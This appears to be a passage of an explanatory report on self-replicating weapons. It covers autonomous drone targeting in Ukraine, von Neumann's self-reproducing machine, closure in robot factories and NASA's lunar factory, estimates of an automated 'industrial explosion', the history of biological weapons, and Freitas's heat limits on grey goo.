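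Some Ukrainian drones come closer to selecting targets without an operator. Ukraine's defence ministry says its medium-range strike drones use AI to navigate without reliable GPS and to identify targets in the final phase of flight, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says an operator can guide a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target without help. Ukraine says that when some drones in the June 2025 attack on Russian air bases lost their signal, they continued along planned routes and their warheads went off automatically once they detected their targets.

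Such a drone is an autonomous weapon if the operator chose only an area and a type of vehicle before losing contact, because the software then selected the target. It is not one if the operator had already picked out a particular aircraft in a photograph. Ukraine has not said how many of its strikes were of each kind.

Drones have shown more autonomy in tests than has been confirmed in combat. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and hit a target by itself, within limits a person had drawn on a map. The risk of mistakes is a strong reason to keep an operator in war. UNN's expert warns that a drone sent 200 km on its own could develop a fault on the way and endanger civilians or its own side's troops.

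Ukraine's defence ministry wants every drone at the front to have computer vision and AI. If it succeeds, millions of drones will carry a camera and a processor that can recognise a vehicle. Letting the drones choose which vehicle to attack might then require new software and a change of policy, but few new parts.

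## What a machine must contain to build a copy of itself

To build another drone, a drone would need tools for making and joining parts, instructions for using those tools, and a way to give the new drone the same tools and instructions. Von Neumann worked out how such a machine could handle its instructions, but later engineers have had more trouble with the parts.

### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a large container among an unlimited supply of loose parts. In his lectures, which Arthur Burks edited as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he suggested ten to fifteen kinds of part, such as girders, "muscles" that contract, tools that join or cut, and simple logic elements. The machine would catch parts as they drifted past, test what they were and put them together. It has four components:

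- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine, using up the description as it works.
- The copier, B, makes copies of a description.
- The controller, C, starts the other two in the right order, attaches a description to the finished machine and cuts it loose.
- The description, written φ(X) for a machine X, lists the steps for building X. It is a chain of girders that works like punched tape.

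None of these can reproduce alone. Together they can, if the tape describes A, B and C themselves. The machine then starts as

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The controller has the copier turn the one description into three. The constructor uses up one of them to build a new A + B + C, which leaves

(A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The controller attaches one description to the new machine and keeps the other. There are now two complete machines, and each can repeat the process.

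In von Neumann's own account, the copier makes only two descriptions. The constructor uses up one and the new machine takes the other, so the parent has none left and cannot reproduce again. A third copy, which the parent keeps, comes from Burks's notes. Without it, only one machine at a time can reproduce, so the population grows by one per cycle instead of doubling.

The machine uses its description both as instructions and as something to copy. The description, φ(A + B + C), covers only the three working units. It need not describe itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, as a photocopier duplicates a page in any language. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle 2004), a survey of replicators, calls this double use the key to avoiding a paradox. Freitas and Gilbreath give the paradox as a common objection to self-copying machines, that a machine's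 complete description of itself must also describe the description, and so on without end. Without a copier, the machine could build a new body but would have no instructions to put in it, so the new body could not build another. Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

Von Neumann considered a machine that would copy an object by inspecting it directly, without a stored description. He thought this much harder to build. The parts of a machine connect in all directions, so it is difficult to keep track of which ones have already been inspected. A tape is easy to copy because its links follow one after another.

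The design can also carry a payload. If the tape describes A + B + C + D, where D is any other device, the machine makes a D each time it reproduces. Von Neumann used this to explain inherited mutations. A random error in the part of the tape that describes A, B or C usually makes the next generation sterile. After an error in the part that describes D, the offspring can still reproduce, but they will make an altered D. In a self-copying weapon, D would include whatever does the damage, so copying errors could change what the weapon does without stopping it from multiplying.

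### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann described his threshold of complexity as the minimum number of parts a machine needs to build others at least as complex as itself. A machine with fewer parts can build only simpler machines. He guessed that the threshold was "in the millions" if the parts were as simple as his girders and muscles, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

A machine can copy itself without reaching von Neumann's threshold. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for the least complexity that would allow evolution, and he knew that a simpler machine could copy itself. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, notes that the computer scientist Christopher Langton later showed that a self-reproducing machine need not be able to build anything else. Pesavento and Renato Nobili published the first full computer version of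 von Neumann's machine, in a grid world similar to his. Its body takes up 6,329 cells of the grid, and its description takes up another 145,315. A self-copying weapon would have to build only itself, so it would not need such a general constructor, and von Neumann's threshold does not set its minimum size.

Von Neumann's lectures also left out where the parts come from and what powers the machine. He said that by assuming ready-made parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and that this half might be the more important one.

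### Closure

Closure is the share of its parts, energy and instructions that a replicating system can supply itself. Freitas and Gilbreath divide it into three requirements. A system has matter closure if it can obtain and shape every material it consists of, energy closure if it can power its own construction, and information closure if it can control the whole process without outside help. To test for parts closure, engineers would list every component of the factory and check that the factory can make each one. It must also make enough of each, fast enough to finish a copy on time.

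The difficulty is that every new tool has parts of its own. If making each part requires, on average, m new parts that were not yet on the list, a design that begins with n parts grows to

n + nm + nm² + … = n/(1 − m)

as long as m is less than one. At m = 0.5 the list doubles, and at 0.9 it becomes ten times as long. If m is one or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible.

Industry as a whole shows that closure is possible. Freitas and Merkle point out that the factories of the United States, as a system, can produce more factories. They also credit a single site, Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, with almost complete parts closure in making cars. Ford brought in iron ore, coal and rubber from its own mines and plantations, and the complex turned them into finished cars. To count as a replicator, River Rouge would have had to build another complex like itself, but it had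 closure only for cars.

Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses as an example of information closure, because viruses copy themselves without anyone directing them. They still call a remotely controlled factory self-replicating if it makes all its own structure. That is reasonable for industry, but the difference matters in war because an opponent could use jamming to stop a replicator that needs instructions by radio.

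### Why 90% closure leaves a supplier in control

Suppose a 100-kilogram robot can make 90 kilograms of each copy from materials around it, but a supplier has to deliver the other 10 kilograms, including the computer chips. If each robot builds one copy a month and deliveries are unlimited, one robot becomes more than a million in 20 months.

Now suppose the supplier can deliver only 100 sets of parts a month. If the robots save the sets they don't need at first, the population can double for nine months, to 512. After the tenth month it grows by 100 a month and would take more than 800 years to reach a million. Growth is then linear, as in an ordinary factory, and the supplier can stop it by ending deliveries. Raising closure to 99% would make each delivery lighter, but the robots would multiply no faster if the last kilogram still included the chips and the supplier had only 100 sets of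 chips a month.

Chips are the hardest part to make locally. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman's observation that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of chips, and they put the ratio at about 35,000 to one. A replicator that made its own chips would have to copy all that equipment in every generation. Many replicators could instead share one chip plant, but then an enemy could stop them all by destroying it. Freitas and Merkle argue that the ratio would be far lower for machines that build with individual atoms.

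Because chips are light, a stockpile of them would be easier to hide or smuggle than the finished robots. If each robot needs 100 grams of chips, one ton is enough for 10,000 robots. But the size of the stockpile would limit how many robots could be built.

### The NASA lunar factory

In 1980 a NASA team tried to design a factory that would need no imports. Freitas, who was on the team, later wrote with Merkle that the factory was meant to supply all its own materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily all its own information, because people on Earth might control some of the work. The design includes a chip plant. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, estimates that the plant would weigh seven tons and use about 20 kilowatts.

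The NASA study discusses importing "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, and mentions that 4 to 10% of a space factory's needs might have to come from outside. But those figures are from earlier studies of factories that would make other products. One such factory, described by the National Space Society, would build solar power satellites. Earth would supply about 4,400 tons of its roughly 100,000 tons of annual output, plus another 3,400 tons for assembling the satellites. The NASA team regarded imports as a way to save money if full closure proved too expensive.

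The best-known numbers in the study, a seed of 100 tons and a replication time of one year, are assumptions. The team chose 100 tons partly because it was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed on the Moon, and partly because other studies and NASA's former administrator had already used the figure. The team's estimates for the separate subsystems added up to between 63 and 146 tons, a wide range that includes the assumed 100. The estimate for the machinery that makes parts ranged from 137 kilograms to more than 20 tons. The factory would need a year to unpack and set itself up before it began replicating, so its first copy would be ready at the end of the second year.

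The team made its most detailed calculation for materials. For each chemical element n, it worked out how much lunar soil the factory must process per ton of new factory:

Rₙ = Oₙ/(Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the finished factory, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that processing recovers, which the team assumed to be 93%. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so a factory that was one-tenth iron would need only 0.8 tons of soil per ton of factory to supply the iron. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million, so a factory that was 1% copper would need about 750 tons of soil per ton of factory. The NASA design uses aluminium wire instead of copper.

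The same soil can yield several elements, so the hardest element to obtain determines how much soil a factory must process. The team's design, which uses 18 elements, would reach full materials closure with 45 tons of soil per ton of factory. A factory using the 84 elements that American industry used would need almost 3,000. A 100-ton copy would therefore take 4,500 tons of soil with the first design and about 300,000 with the second. Yet both designs would pass 90% closure with no more than 14 tons of soil per ton of factory. Most of the soil would be processed to obtain the last few per cent of the materials, which is why Freitas and Gilbreath thought that importing 5 to 10% might be more economical.

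The case for parts closure is weaker, because the study made it plausible but did not demonstrate it. The appendix assumes that the seed has about a million parts of roughly a thousand kinds, averaging 100 grams each. It proposes to make most of them by plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining. A casting robot would have about 30 seconds to shape the mould for each part. The team did not list the parts, because even for a simple system that could take tens of thousands of hours. Instead, it argued that the factory would consist mostly of common items such as bolts, shafts and springs, and that these processes can make them.

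Later researchers have been more doubtful about chips in particular. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) concludes that making transistors on the Moon is not feasible and proposes vacuum tubes instead. Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* describes a paper by Velin Yordanov and Georgi Sotirov, of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, who call the problem the "Silicon Gap". Early lunar industry could not reproduce the purity, cleanrooms and long production chains that modern electronics require.

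*Bootstrapping Space Industry* proposes starting with a system that cannot fully copy itself and increasing its closure over about 20 years. People would at first operate the equipment remotely. The smallest version of the plan would land 12 tons on the Moon and end with 156 tons of equipment, including 60 humanoid robots. This approach may be more realistic than landing a seed that already has full closure, but the system would depend on its supplier for much longer.

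A replicator on Earth, unlike the lunar factory, could take chips from discarded or stolen electronics. It would then depend on human industry without needing anyone's consent, much as a computer worm does. But it would have to find suitable chips, remove them undamaged and adapt its design to whatever it found, which is much harder than fitting identical parts from a supplier.

### The machines that researchers have built

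Freitas and Gilbreath planned to develop their factory in stages. Early versions would assemble copies from finished parts. A later one would receive only metal bars, ingots and sheets, and the last would start from ores and soil. Freitas and Merkle estimate that more than 10⁷⁰ classes of physical replicator are possible in theory. Researchers have built only a few, and nearly all of these assemble copies from finished parts.

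| Machine | What people supplied | What the machine did | Own parts | Own energy | Own instructions | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's blocks, 1950s | Finished blocks; shaking | Locked loose blocks into its own pattern | None | None | Yes, but only a choice of two patterns | As many as the blocks allow |
| Cornell's cubes, 2005 | Finished, programmed cubes; a powered table | Stacked cubes into a copy | None | None | None passed on; each cube came with the program | One shown |
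| RepRap printer, 2008 | Motors, electronics, metal rods, plastic, power, labour | Printed plastic parts | Some | None | None; people provide the files | Several, with a person assembling each printer |
| Frog-cell clusters, 2021 | Fresh living cells | Pushed cells into piles | None | Only what the cells had stored | Only the cells' own DNA | Up to two, or four with a computer-designed shape |
| MIT's assembler robots, 2022 | Finished building blocks | Placed and joined blocks | None | None | None | No complete, unaided copy |
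| Columbia's bar robots, 2025 | Finished motorised bars | Joined bars and absorbed more | None | None | None | None; they grew |

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose made his wooden blocks with his son Roger. Separate blocks shaken in a tray bump into one another without locking. If the tray also contains a locked pair, the pair's tilt makes neighbouring blocks tilt and lock in the same way. The blocks can lock in two patterns, and copies take the pattern of the original pair, so the blocks pass on one bit of information. In 2005 Saul Griffith and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) copied a string of five electronic tiles by a similar method, with loose tiles drifting on an air table.

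The cubes that Victor Zykov and colleagues demonstrated at Cornell University in 2005 look much more like a robot that builds robots. Each cube has two halves that swivel against each other, and electromagnets that let it grip other cubes. A stack of four bends over, picks up loose cubes and stacks them beside itself, and the unfinished copy helps to complete itself. This takes about two and a half minutes, and people only have to supply more cubes. But every cube came from the workshop with a motor, a processor and the full copying program, so the parent, unlike von Neumann's machine, did not have to pass on a description. It reproduced only the arrangement of the cubes, just as the Lego robot of 2003 had reproduced only the arrangement of its four components.

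The Cornell robot's parts closure, like the RepRap's, depends on what counts as raw material. The robot has full closure if whole cubes count, but a military planner can avoid this confusion by asking who makes the cubes.

The RepRap printer is the only machine in the table that makes some of its parts from simple feedstock, but every generation still needed shops and a willing owner.

Sam Kriegman and colleagues (2021) studied clusters of about 3,000 cells from frog embryos. The clusters swim with tiny beating hairs, and when the researchers put them in a dish with loose frog cells, the swimming clusters pushed the loose cells into piles. Within about five days, the larger piles developed into new clusters that could swim and gather cells themselves. Copying usually stopped after one or two generations. A computer search then found a C-shaped cluster that gathers cells more effectively,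 which extended copying to as many as four generations.

The parent clusters only had to push loose frog embryo cells together, because each cell already had its own DNA, stored energy and ability to stick to other cells. Researchers also had to supply fresh cells for every round. Moving material around can therefore be enough for reproduction if the material is capable enough, but a weapon would not find loose frog embryo cells in its surroundings.

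More recent modular robots add flexibility but not closure. Amira Abdel-Rahman and colleagues at MIT (2022) designed robots that assemble lattice blocks that carry power and data. The robots are made of similar blocks, so in principle they can build structures, more robots or larger robots. The team studied much of the planning in simulation, and MIT said at the time that a fully autonomous self-replicating system was still years away.

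Philippe Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University (2025) built robots from motorised bars with magnetic ends. The bars can join into larger shapes, and a robot can pick up more bars. One pyramid-shaped robot added a bar as a walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. The robots can also take bars from other robots, so with enough compatible machines nearby, they could replace losses or grow without a new delivery of parts. At present, the only compatible machines are ones that people have built to the same design.

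## Robot industries that build more robots

Industry as a whole can already build more factories, but it needs people to run the mines, drive the trucks and assemble the products, and it cannot manufacture people. If robots could do all of that work, industry could build its own workers and grow as fast as it could build more of itself.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) named this process in *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, and estimated that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. Forethought's podcast summary, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divides the process into three phases: first AI directs human workers, then autonomous machines replicate, and finally factories build with individual atoms. The second phase requires AI that can do nearly any job, but no new physics.

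### How the loop would work

Suppose robots run a mine, a smelter, a machine-tool plant, a chip plant, a power station and a robot factory. The machine-tool plant turns some of the smelter's metal into equipment for a second mine, a second smelter and so on, and new robots staff them. The system has doubled only when every kind of site has doubled. If the robot factory doubled but the power station did not, many of the new robots would stand idle.

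The speed of the loop depends mainly on how much a site produces compared with what it cost to build. For one industry that makes everything it needs and reinvests all its output, the growth rate is

g = (1 − a − d)/b

For each dollar of an industry's yearly output, a is the value of the materials and energy the industry uses up, d is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and b is the value of the equipment and buildings it needs. If a is 0.4, d is 0.1 and b is 1, the industry grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles every 1.4 years. If it needs twice as much equipment and buildings, so that b is 2, it doubles every 2.8 years.

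Robots themselves would be a small part of b. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Industry could not double that fast, because each robot needs machines to operate, a building to work in and metal to work on. In the fastest-growing economy Binder models, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4% of output, construction for almost 20% and machinery for 17%.

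Construction time slows growth further, since a half-built factory produces nothing. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, one of Binder's technical articles, illustrates this with a simple model in which new equipment starts work only after a delay L. If A is the growth rate without the delay, then

g = A × e^(−gL)

The exponential term appears because the equipment starting work today came from the smaller economy of L years ago. With a half-year delay, an industry that would otherwise double every year takes 1.3 years to double. If its equipment were ten times as productive, it would double in about five weeks without the delay but in nearly four months with it. Waiting for buildings therefore slows a faster-growing industry by a larger factor.

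### Estimates of the doubling time

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate how fast the robot population could grow by calculating how soon a robot's earnings would pay for another robot. They conclude that the population could plausibly double within months. The calculation assumes that factory construction is not a bottleneck. This assumption is more realistic for the first robots, which would enter an economy with plenty of factories, than for the hundred-millionth.

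Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, includes the factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* extends the one-industry formula to 398 industries, using US government tables from 2017 that record what each industry buys from the others. Companion data cover equipment and buildings. The balance is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the yearly output of every industry, and the tables A, D and B play the parts of a, d and b. (This A is a table of purchases, not the growth rate in the delay formula.) Only one value of g lets all the industries expand in step, and it is the fastest growth the economy can sustain. Von Neumann worked out how to find it, in economic work separate from his self-reproducing machines.

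Binder then adds complications one at a time. The doubling times below, in months, follow from his growth rates.

| Assumption added | Plants as busy as today | Plants staffed around the clock | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Equipment takes a month to enter service, buildings six | 18 | 14 | 9 |
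| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

He expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. Consumption makes the largest difference, and it depends more on political choices than on engineering. A government preparing for war could hold consumption down.

These figures assume today's production methods. Part 3 of the series estimates four to eight months if industry redesigned its methods for cheap robot labour. Industry could do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that need more workers but less equipment. Binder calculates that American industry's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with machinery. He is less confident in the four-to-eight-month estimate because it relies on guesses about how far industry could change its methods.

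All these doubling times describe an economy that already makes the right mix of goods, but the present American economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* models the changeover and finds that, with half of output reinvested and a half-year construction delay, energy production would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. In a version of the model without construction delays, the robot population passes 20 million in about the fourth year. Binder compares this with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, based on a study of robot component suppliers, that factories could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged.

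### Energy, mining and chips

Energy is the clearest limit on growth. If a power system takes P years to generate the energy that went into building it, an economy that relies on it cannot grow faster than 1/P a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* puts P at 1.6 years for present-day solar power, longer than the payback time of any other sector Binder lists. Fossil fuels allow faster growth, but building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's oil reserves.

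With solar power and four hours of battery storage, Binder's economy would double in about 18 months instead of 11. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so 18 months is probably too optimistic for that technology. He also designed a system of thin panels that would last only a year but generate the energy used to make them in about ten days. If energy were the only limit, the economy could then double in a few weeks. But some of the technology is not in large-scale use, and Binder thinks that robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, might limit growth more than energy does.

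MacAskill and Moorhouse compare industry with living things, pointing out that duckweed can double its mass in under two days. Binder replies that fast-growing algae cannot generate electricity or move energy over long distances. Biology shows that rapid copying is physically possible, but gives little indication of how soon an industry could do it.

Mining looks like a smaller obstacle. Richer ores run out first, and the average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% now. Binder estimates that the first several doublings would require two to three times as much equipment per ton of copper, nickel, lead or zinc. Because metal mining is a small part of the economy, poorer ores would barely change the doubling time. By the time the economy was ten times its present size, copper miners would be close to having to use ores that are far harder to extract metal from. But aluminium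 could replace copper in most electrical uses.

Binder's case on chips is weaker. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, a reader suggested that it would be hard to double production of the most advanced chips every year. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the necessary equipment and that industry could offset long delivery times by building more capacity, but he admitted that he had not looked into this in detail. That small share is little reassurance if growth still has to wait for chips. Another reader asked whether the problem applied to all chips or mainly to the most advanced, whose production may be much harder to expand.

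How much computing power the robots would need is also very uncertain. Binder relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. With plants staffed around the clock, doubling would take 18 months instead of 11 if both robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes. He accepts that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth severely, though he expects them to fall.

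### Slow construction, regulation and missing skills

Most large factories take one to two years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could make three to six months normal. His result doesn't depend heavily on construction speed. Even if every building tied up resources for an average of two years before it became useful, the doubling time in his basic model would rise only from 11 to 17 months, because about half of the investment is in equipment, which arrives sooner.

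*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, considers nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. Binder accepts that regulation would slow the process but doubts that it could stop it, because a country that refused robots would fall behind one that allowed them. He adds that such an economy could be built almost anywhere. This claim seems too strong if the economy has to include advanced chip plants, which take years to set up and need highly specialised equipment.

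Some jobs may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. But this works only if they can learn it. If the remaining task were maintaining the most difficult chip-making machines, most former drivers and shop assistants would be of little help.

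One reader asked who would buy so much output. Another answered that governments could use it in an arms race, which has no natural limit. If so, the argument for the fastest growth depends partly on military competition.

The person who reposted Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the estimates in the tables of how quickly industry could expand all assume that machines can do all the necessary work. Binder himself says that current AI systems are not close to being able to do this.

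### Robots that work in robot factories

In 2026 the Chinese company UBTech opened a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, where robots help make humanoid robots. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie*, UBTech's Cruzr robots unload components, stack them on pallets and carry them around the building. Robotic arms, remotely operated manipulators and self-driving carts help with final assembly. Vesti.bg's *Ерата на машините* adds that the Cruzr robots work alongside people. The humanoids therefore seem to do mostly warehouse work, and UBTech's suppliers still make the gears, actuators and sensors. According to Fronda's *Fabryka przyszłości już działa*, a company vice-president said that mass production could not exist without China's supply chain.

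UBTech claims that the plant can make a robot every ten minutes and 10,000 a year, and TechRadar's *UBTech reveals world-first robot factory that can build an android* repeats both figures. At that pace, the plant could make 10,000 robots a year by running about 32 hours a week, so the annual figure does not imply a factory that runs day and night without people.

UBTech also reported selling 16,123 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. Most were probably not full-size. The company's revenue for the period was $178.8 million, or at most about $11,100 per robot, and at the end of 2025 it had the capacity to make only a little over 6,000 full-size humanoids a year. How many of the robots came from Liuzhou is also unclear.

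Other Chinese companies have announced similar numbers. Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* reports that Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision run a line that can make about 10,000 humanoids a year, and that Agibot has reached 10,000 units. MERICS, a German think tank on China, independently counted about 12,800 humanoids made in the country in 2025, according to HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* (2026).

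Industrial robots, mostly mechanical arms, are far more numerous. Chinese factories made about 635,000 of them in the first seven months of 2026, nearly 29% more than a year earlier, according to the national statistics office. Output growing at that rate doubles every 2.7 years. Ordinary investment and demand can explain that growth, so it is not evidence that robots' own labour has begun to increase their numbers.

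Today's humanoids could not take over the remaining work either. Industry executives quoted in *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) say that the machines still struggle with tasks that require intuition or a departure from a programmed routine. A factory without people would face such tasks whenever equipment needed repair or a part was faulty.

### Mass production or self-replication?

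UBTech's plant counts as mass production on all three questions from the first section. People still do part of the building, suppliers provide the parts and energy, and a finished robot cannot set up another plant. The plant differs slightly from a drone factory because some of its robots can work there and add to its capacity.

If the loop were complete, the industry as a whole would count as self-replicating, as in NASA's lunar factory. Robots would do the building, the industry's own mines and power stations would supply it, and each new set of mines and factories could build the next. A single surviving robot could not restart the growth, and an enemy could still attack the power stations and chip plants. The industry's drones would be ordinary mass-produced weapons, but their number could grow exponentially without any drone copying itself.

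## Living organisms and molecular machines as weapons that multiply

Disease agents are the only physical weapons that already copy themselves, and several states spent decades developing them. A contagious disease, unlike a robot industry, can start again from one infected person. Scientists have since described two other self-copying weapons that do not yet exist: molecular machines that would turn living matter into copies of themselves, and bacteria made of mirror-image molecules.

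### Why states wanted disease agents but distrusted contagious ones

A disease agent copies itself using material from the victim's body, so a very small amount can be enough to start with, whereas a shell must carry all its explosive. If the victims infect other people, the attacker doesn't have to manufacture any more of the agent to reach them. Disease therefore seemed to offer the effect of a large arsenal at low cost.

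A biological agent that does not spread between people multiplies inside each victim, but the number of victims still depends on how much the attacker delivers, as with ordinary munitions. The United States relied mainly on such agents in its biological weapons programme, which ran from the Second World War until 1969. It gave up most of the multiplication that contagion would have provided in return for some control over who would fall ill.

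Contagion makes the result very hard to predict. Suppose each case infects R other people on average. If R is 0.9, ten initial cases lead to about 100 in total and the outbreak dies out. If R is 1.1 and nobody is immune, about 18% of the population catches the disease in the simplest textbook model of an epidemic, or 9 million people in a country of 50 million. Crowding, season, quarantine and people's own caution can each change R by more than 0.2. A planner could not know in advance whether an attack would cause a hundred cases or millions, or in which country they would occur.

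The attacker's own side is also at risk. *Factories of Death* (1994), by the historian Sheldon Harris, recounts how Japanese troops fell ill in 1942 after they entered parts of China that their own army had contaminated. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes a programme that included contagious agents. Ken Alibek, who helped run it before he left for the United States in 1992, said planners intended such agents for targets far from Soviet territory. Because infected people travel, that distance could delay an outbreak at home but not rule it out.

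When President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, he said that such weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He also had other reasons, including that the large American nuclear arsenal made them unnecessary for deterrence. The risk of uncontrolled spread did not stop every government. The Soviet Union secretly continued its programme even after it joined the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons.

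### Drexler's assemblers and the grey goo scenario

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecular-scale machines that would build things by bringing reactive molecules together in precise positions. Assemblers might also build other assemblers, and Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem, though he noted that the replicators need not be grey or gooey. He worried about both laboratory accidents and deliberate abuse.

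Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize, thought that no such machine could exist. His answer to how soon these robots would arrive, given in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* in 2001, was "never". The mailing-list post *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics* quotes his two objections at length. To control a reaction completely, an assembler would have to hold every atom involved, and there isn't room for that many "fingers" in a space about a nanometre across. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom would cling to the tool moving it.

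Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. The argument continued in four letters that Baum (2003) introduced in *Nanotechnology*, a feature in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler pointed out that enzymes, and the ribosomes that make proteins in cells, do precise chemistry without gripping single atoms. Smalley accepted the example but replied that the enzymes we know of work in water, and that living things that depend on them cannot make silicon crystals, steel or copper. He concluded that a water-based assembler would be limited to roughly what biology can make, while a dry one would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

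Drexler answered that a machine can control a reaction by choosing which molecules meet, where, and at what angle. The atoms within each molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so the machine doesn't have to hold each one separately. Smalley objected that a rigid tool can set only the six numbers that describe a molecule's position and tilt, while a reaction among ten atoms involves thirty coordinates. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce some reaction, but usually not the one you want, and that the reactions that would work reliably this way probably make up "a very, very short list".

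The disagreement is therefore about how long that list is, and neither man had experiments that could settle it. Smalley's argument gives good reason to doubt that a dry assembler could build almost anything. It does not show that small self-copying machines are impossible, since every bacterium is one, and a replicator needs only the reactions that make its own parts. A later review by the US National Research Council found that the reliability of such manufacturing systems was very difficult to predict and that no experiments appeared to support the predictions, and it recommended doing the experiments. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes the review with approval.

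### How heat would slow molecular replicators

Robert Freitas, who had worked on NASA's lunar factory, asked in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) how fast grey goo could spread if someone managed to build it. He assumed that the smallest replicator able to live on natural organic matter would contain about 70 million atoms, roughly as much material as the smallest living cells. He thought it might copy itself in about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

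Starting from a single replicator of this kind, the population would have to double about 109 times to use up all the carbon in living things. That would take a little over two hours if nothing slowed it down. Freitas then examined what would limit this growth.

Living matter is unusual in supplying both carbon and energy. Ordinary rock contains very little usable energy, so he was not worried about replicators eating the Earth's crust. A shortage of some elements could slow growth considerably. The molecular machines that Drexler had designed contained far more sulphur than living things do, and a replicator that had to wait for enough of it might take up to 41 times as long to make each copy, though a different design could use less. Replicators drifting at average wind speed from a single starting point would also need nearly a month to reach the far side of the planet.

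Waste heat is the hardest of these limits to avoid. Every kilogram of new replicators releases heat as they are built, and the Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more of it into space. Freitas calculated the shortest possible time for the last doubling, when the replicators consume the second half of the biosphere, as

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

Here E is the heat that the last doubling releases, R is the Earth's radius, T is its surface temperature and S is the heat it absorbs from the Sun. The constant σ relates temperature to radiation, and ε, which Freitas set at 0.97, measures how well the surface radiates. The bracketed term is the extra heat the planet can shed at temperature T. His simplified Earth averages about 8°C before the replicators begin multiplying.

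| Average surface temperature | Last doubling if building 1 kg releases 100 megajoules | Last doubling if it releases 0.1 megajoules |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Above 100°C, water boils away and the replicators can no longer use chemistry that depends on it. Freitas thought that 100 megajoules per kilogram was realistic for early machines, and concluded that a population replicating slowly enough to warm the Earth by only 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. That figure covers only the last doubling, and by his rule the earlier doublings that heat slows down would together take about another 20 months.

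The rule follows from the fixed amount of heat the planet can shed. Once the replicators reach that limit, they can add only a fixed mass each second, however many there are. Growth becomes linear, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the temperature may not exceed 27°C, they reach the limit after consuming 0.001% of living matter. The remaining 17 doublings then take about seven months instead of less than half an hour.

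Heat doesn't stop the growth, though, and the delay helps only if someone notices the warming and can do something about it. Freitas proposed infrared monitoring from satellites, defensive machines that do not replicate, and a moratorium on experiments with free-living artificial replicators other than biological ones. He also worked out how many defenders would be needed. If a defender takes a time d to disable a replicator that copies itself in a time τ, the defenders can hold the population steady when

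defenders' mass ≥ (d/τ) × replicators' mass

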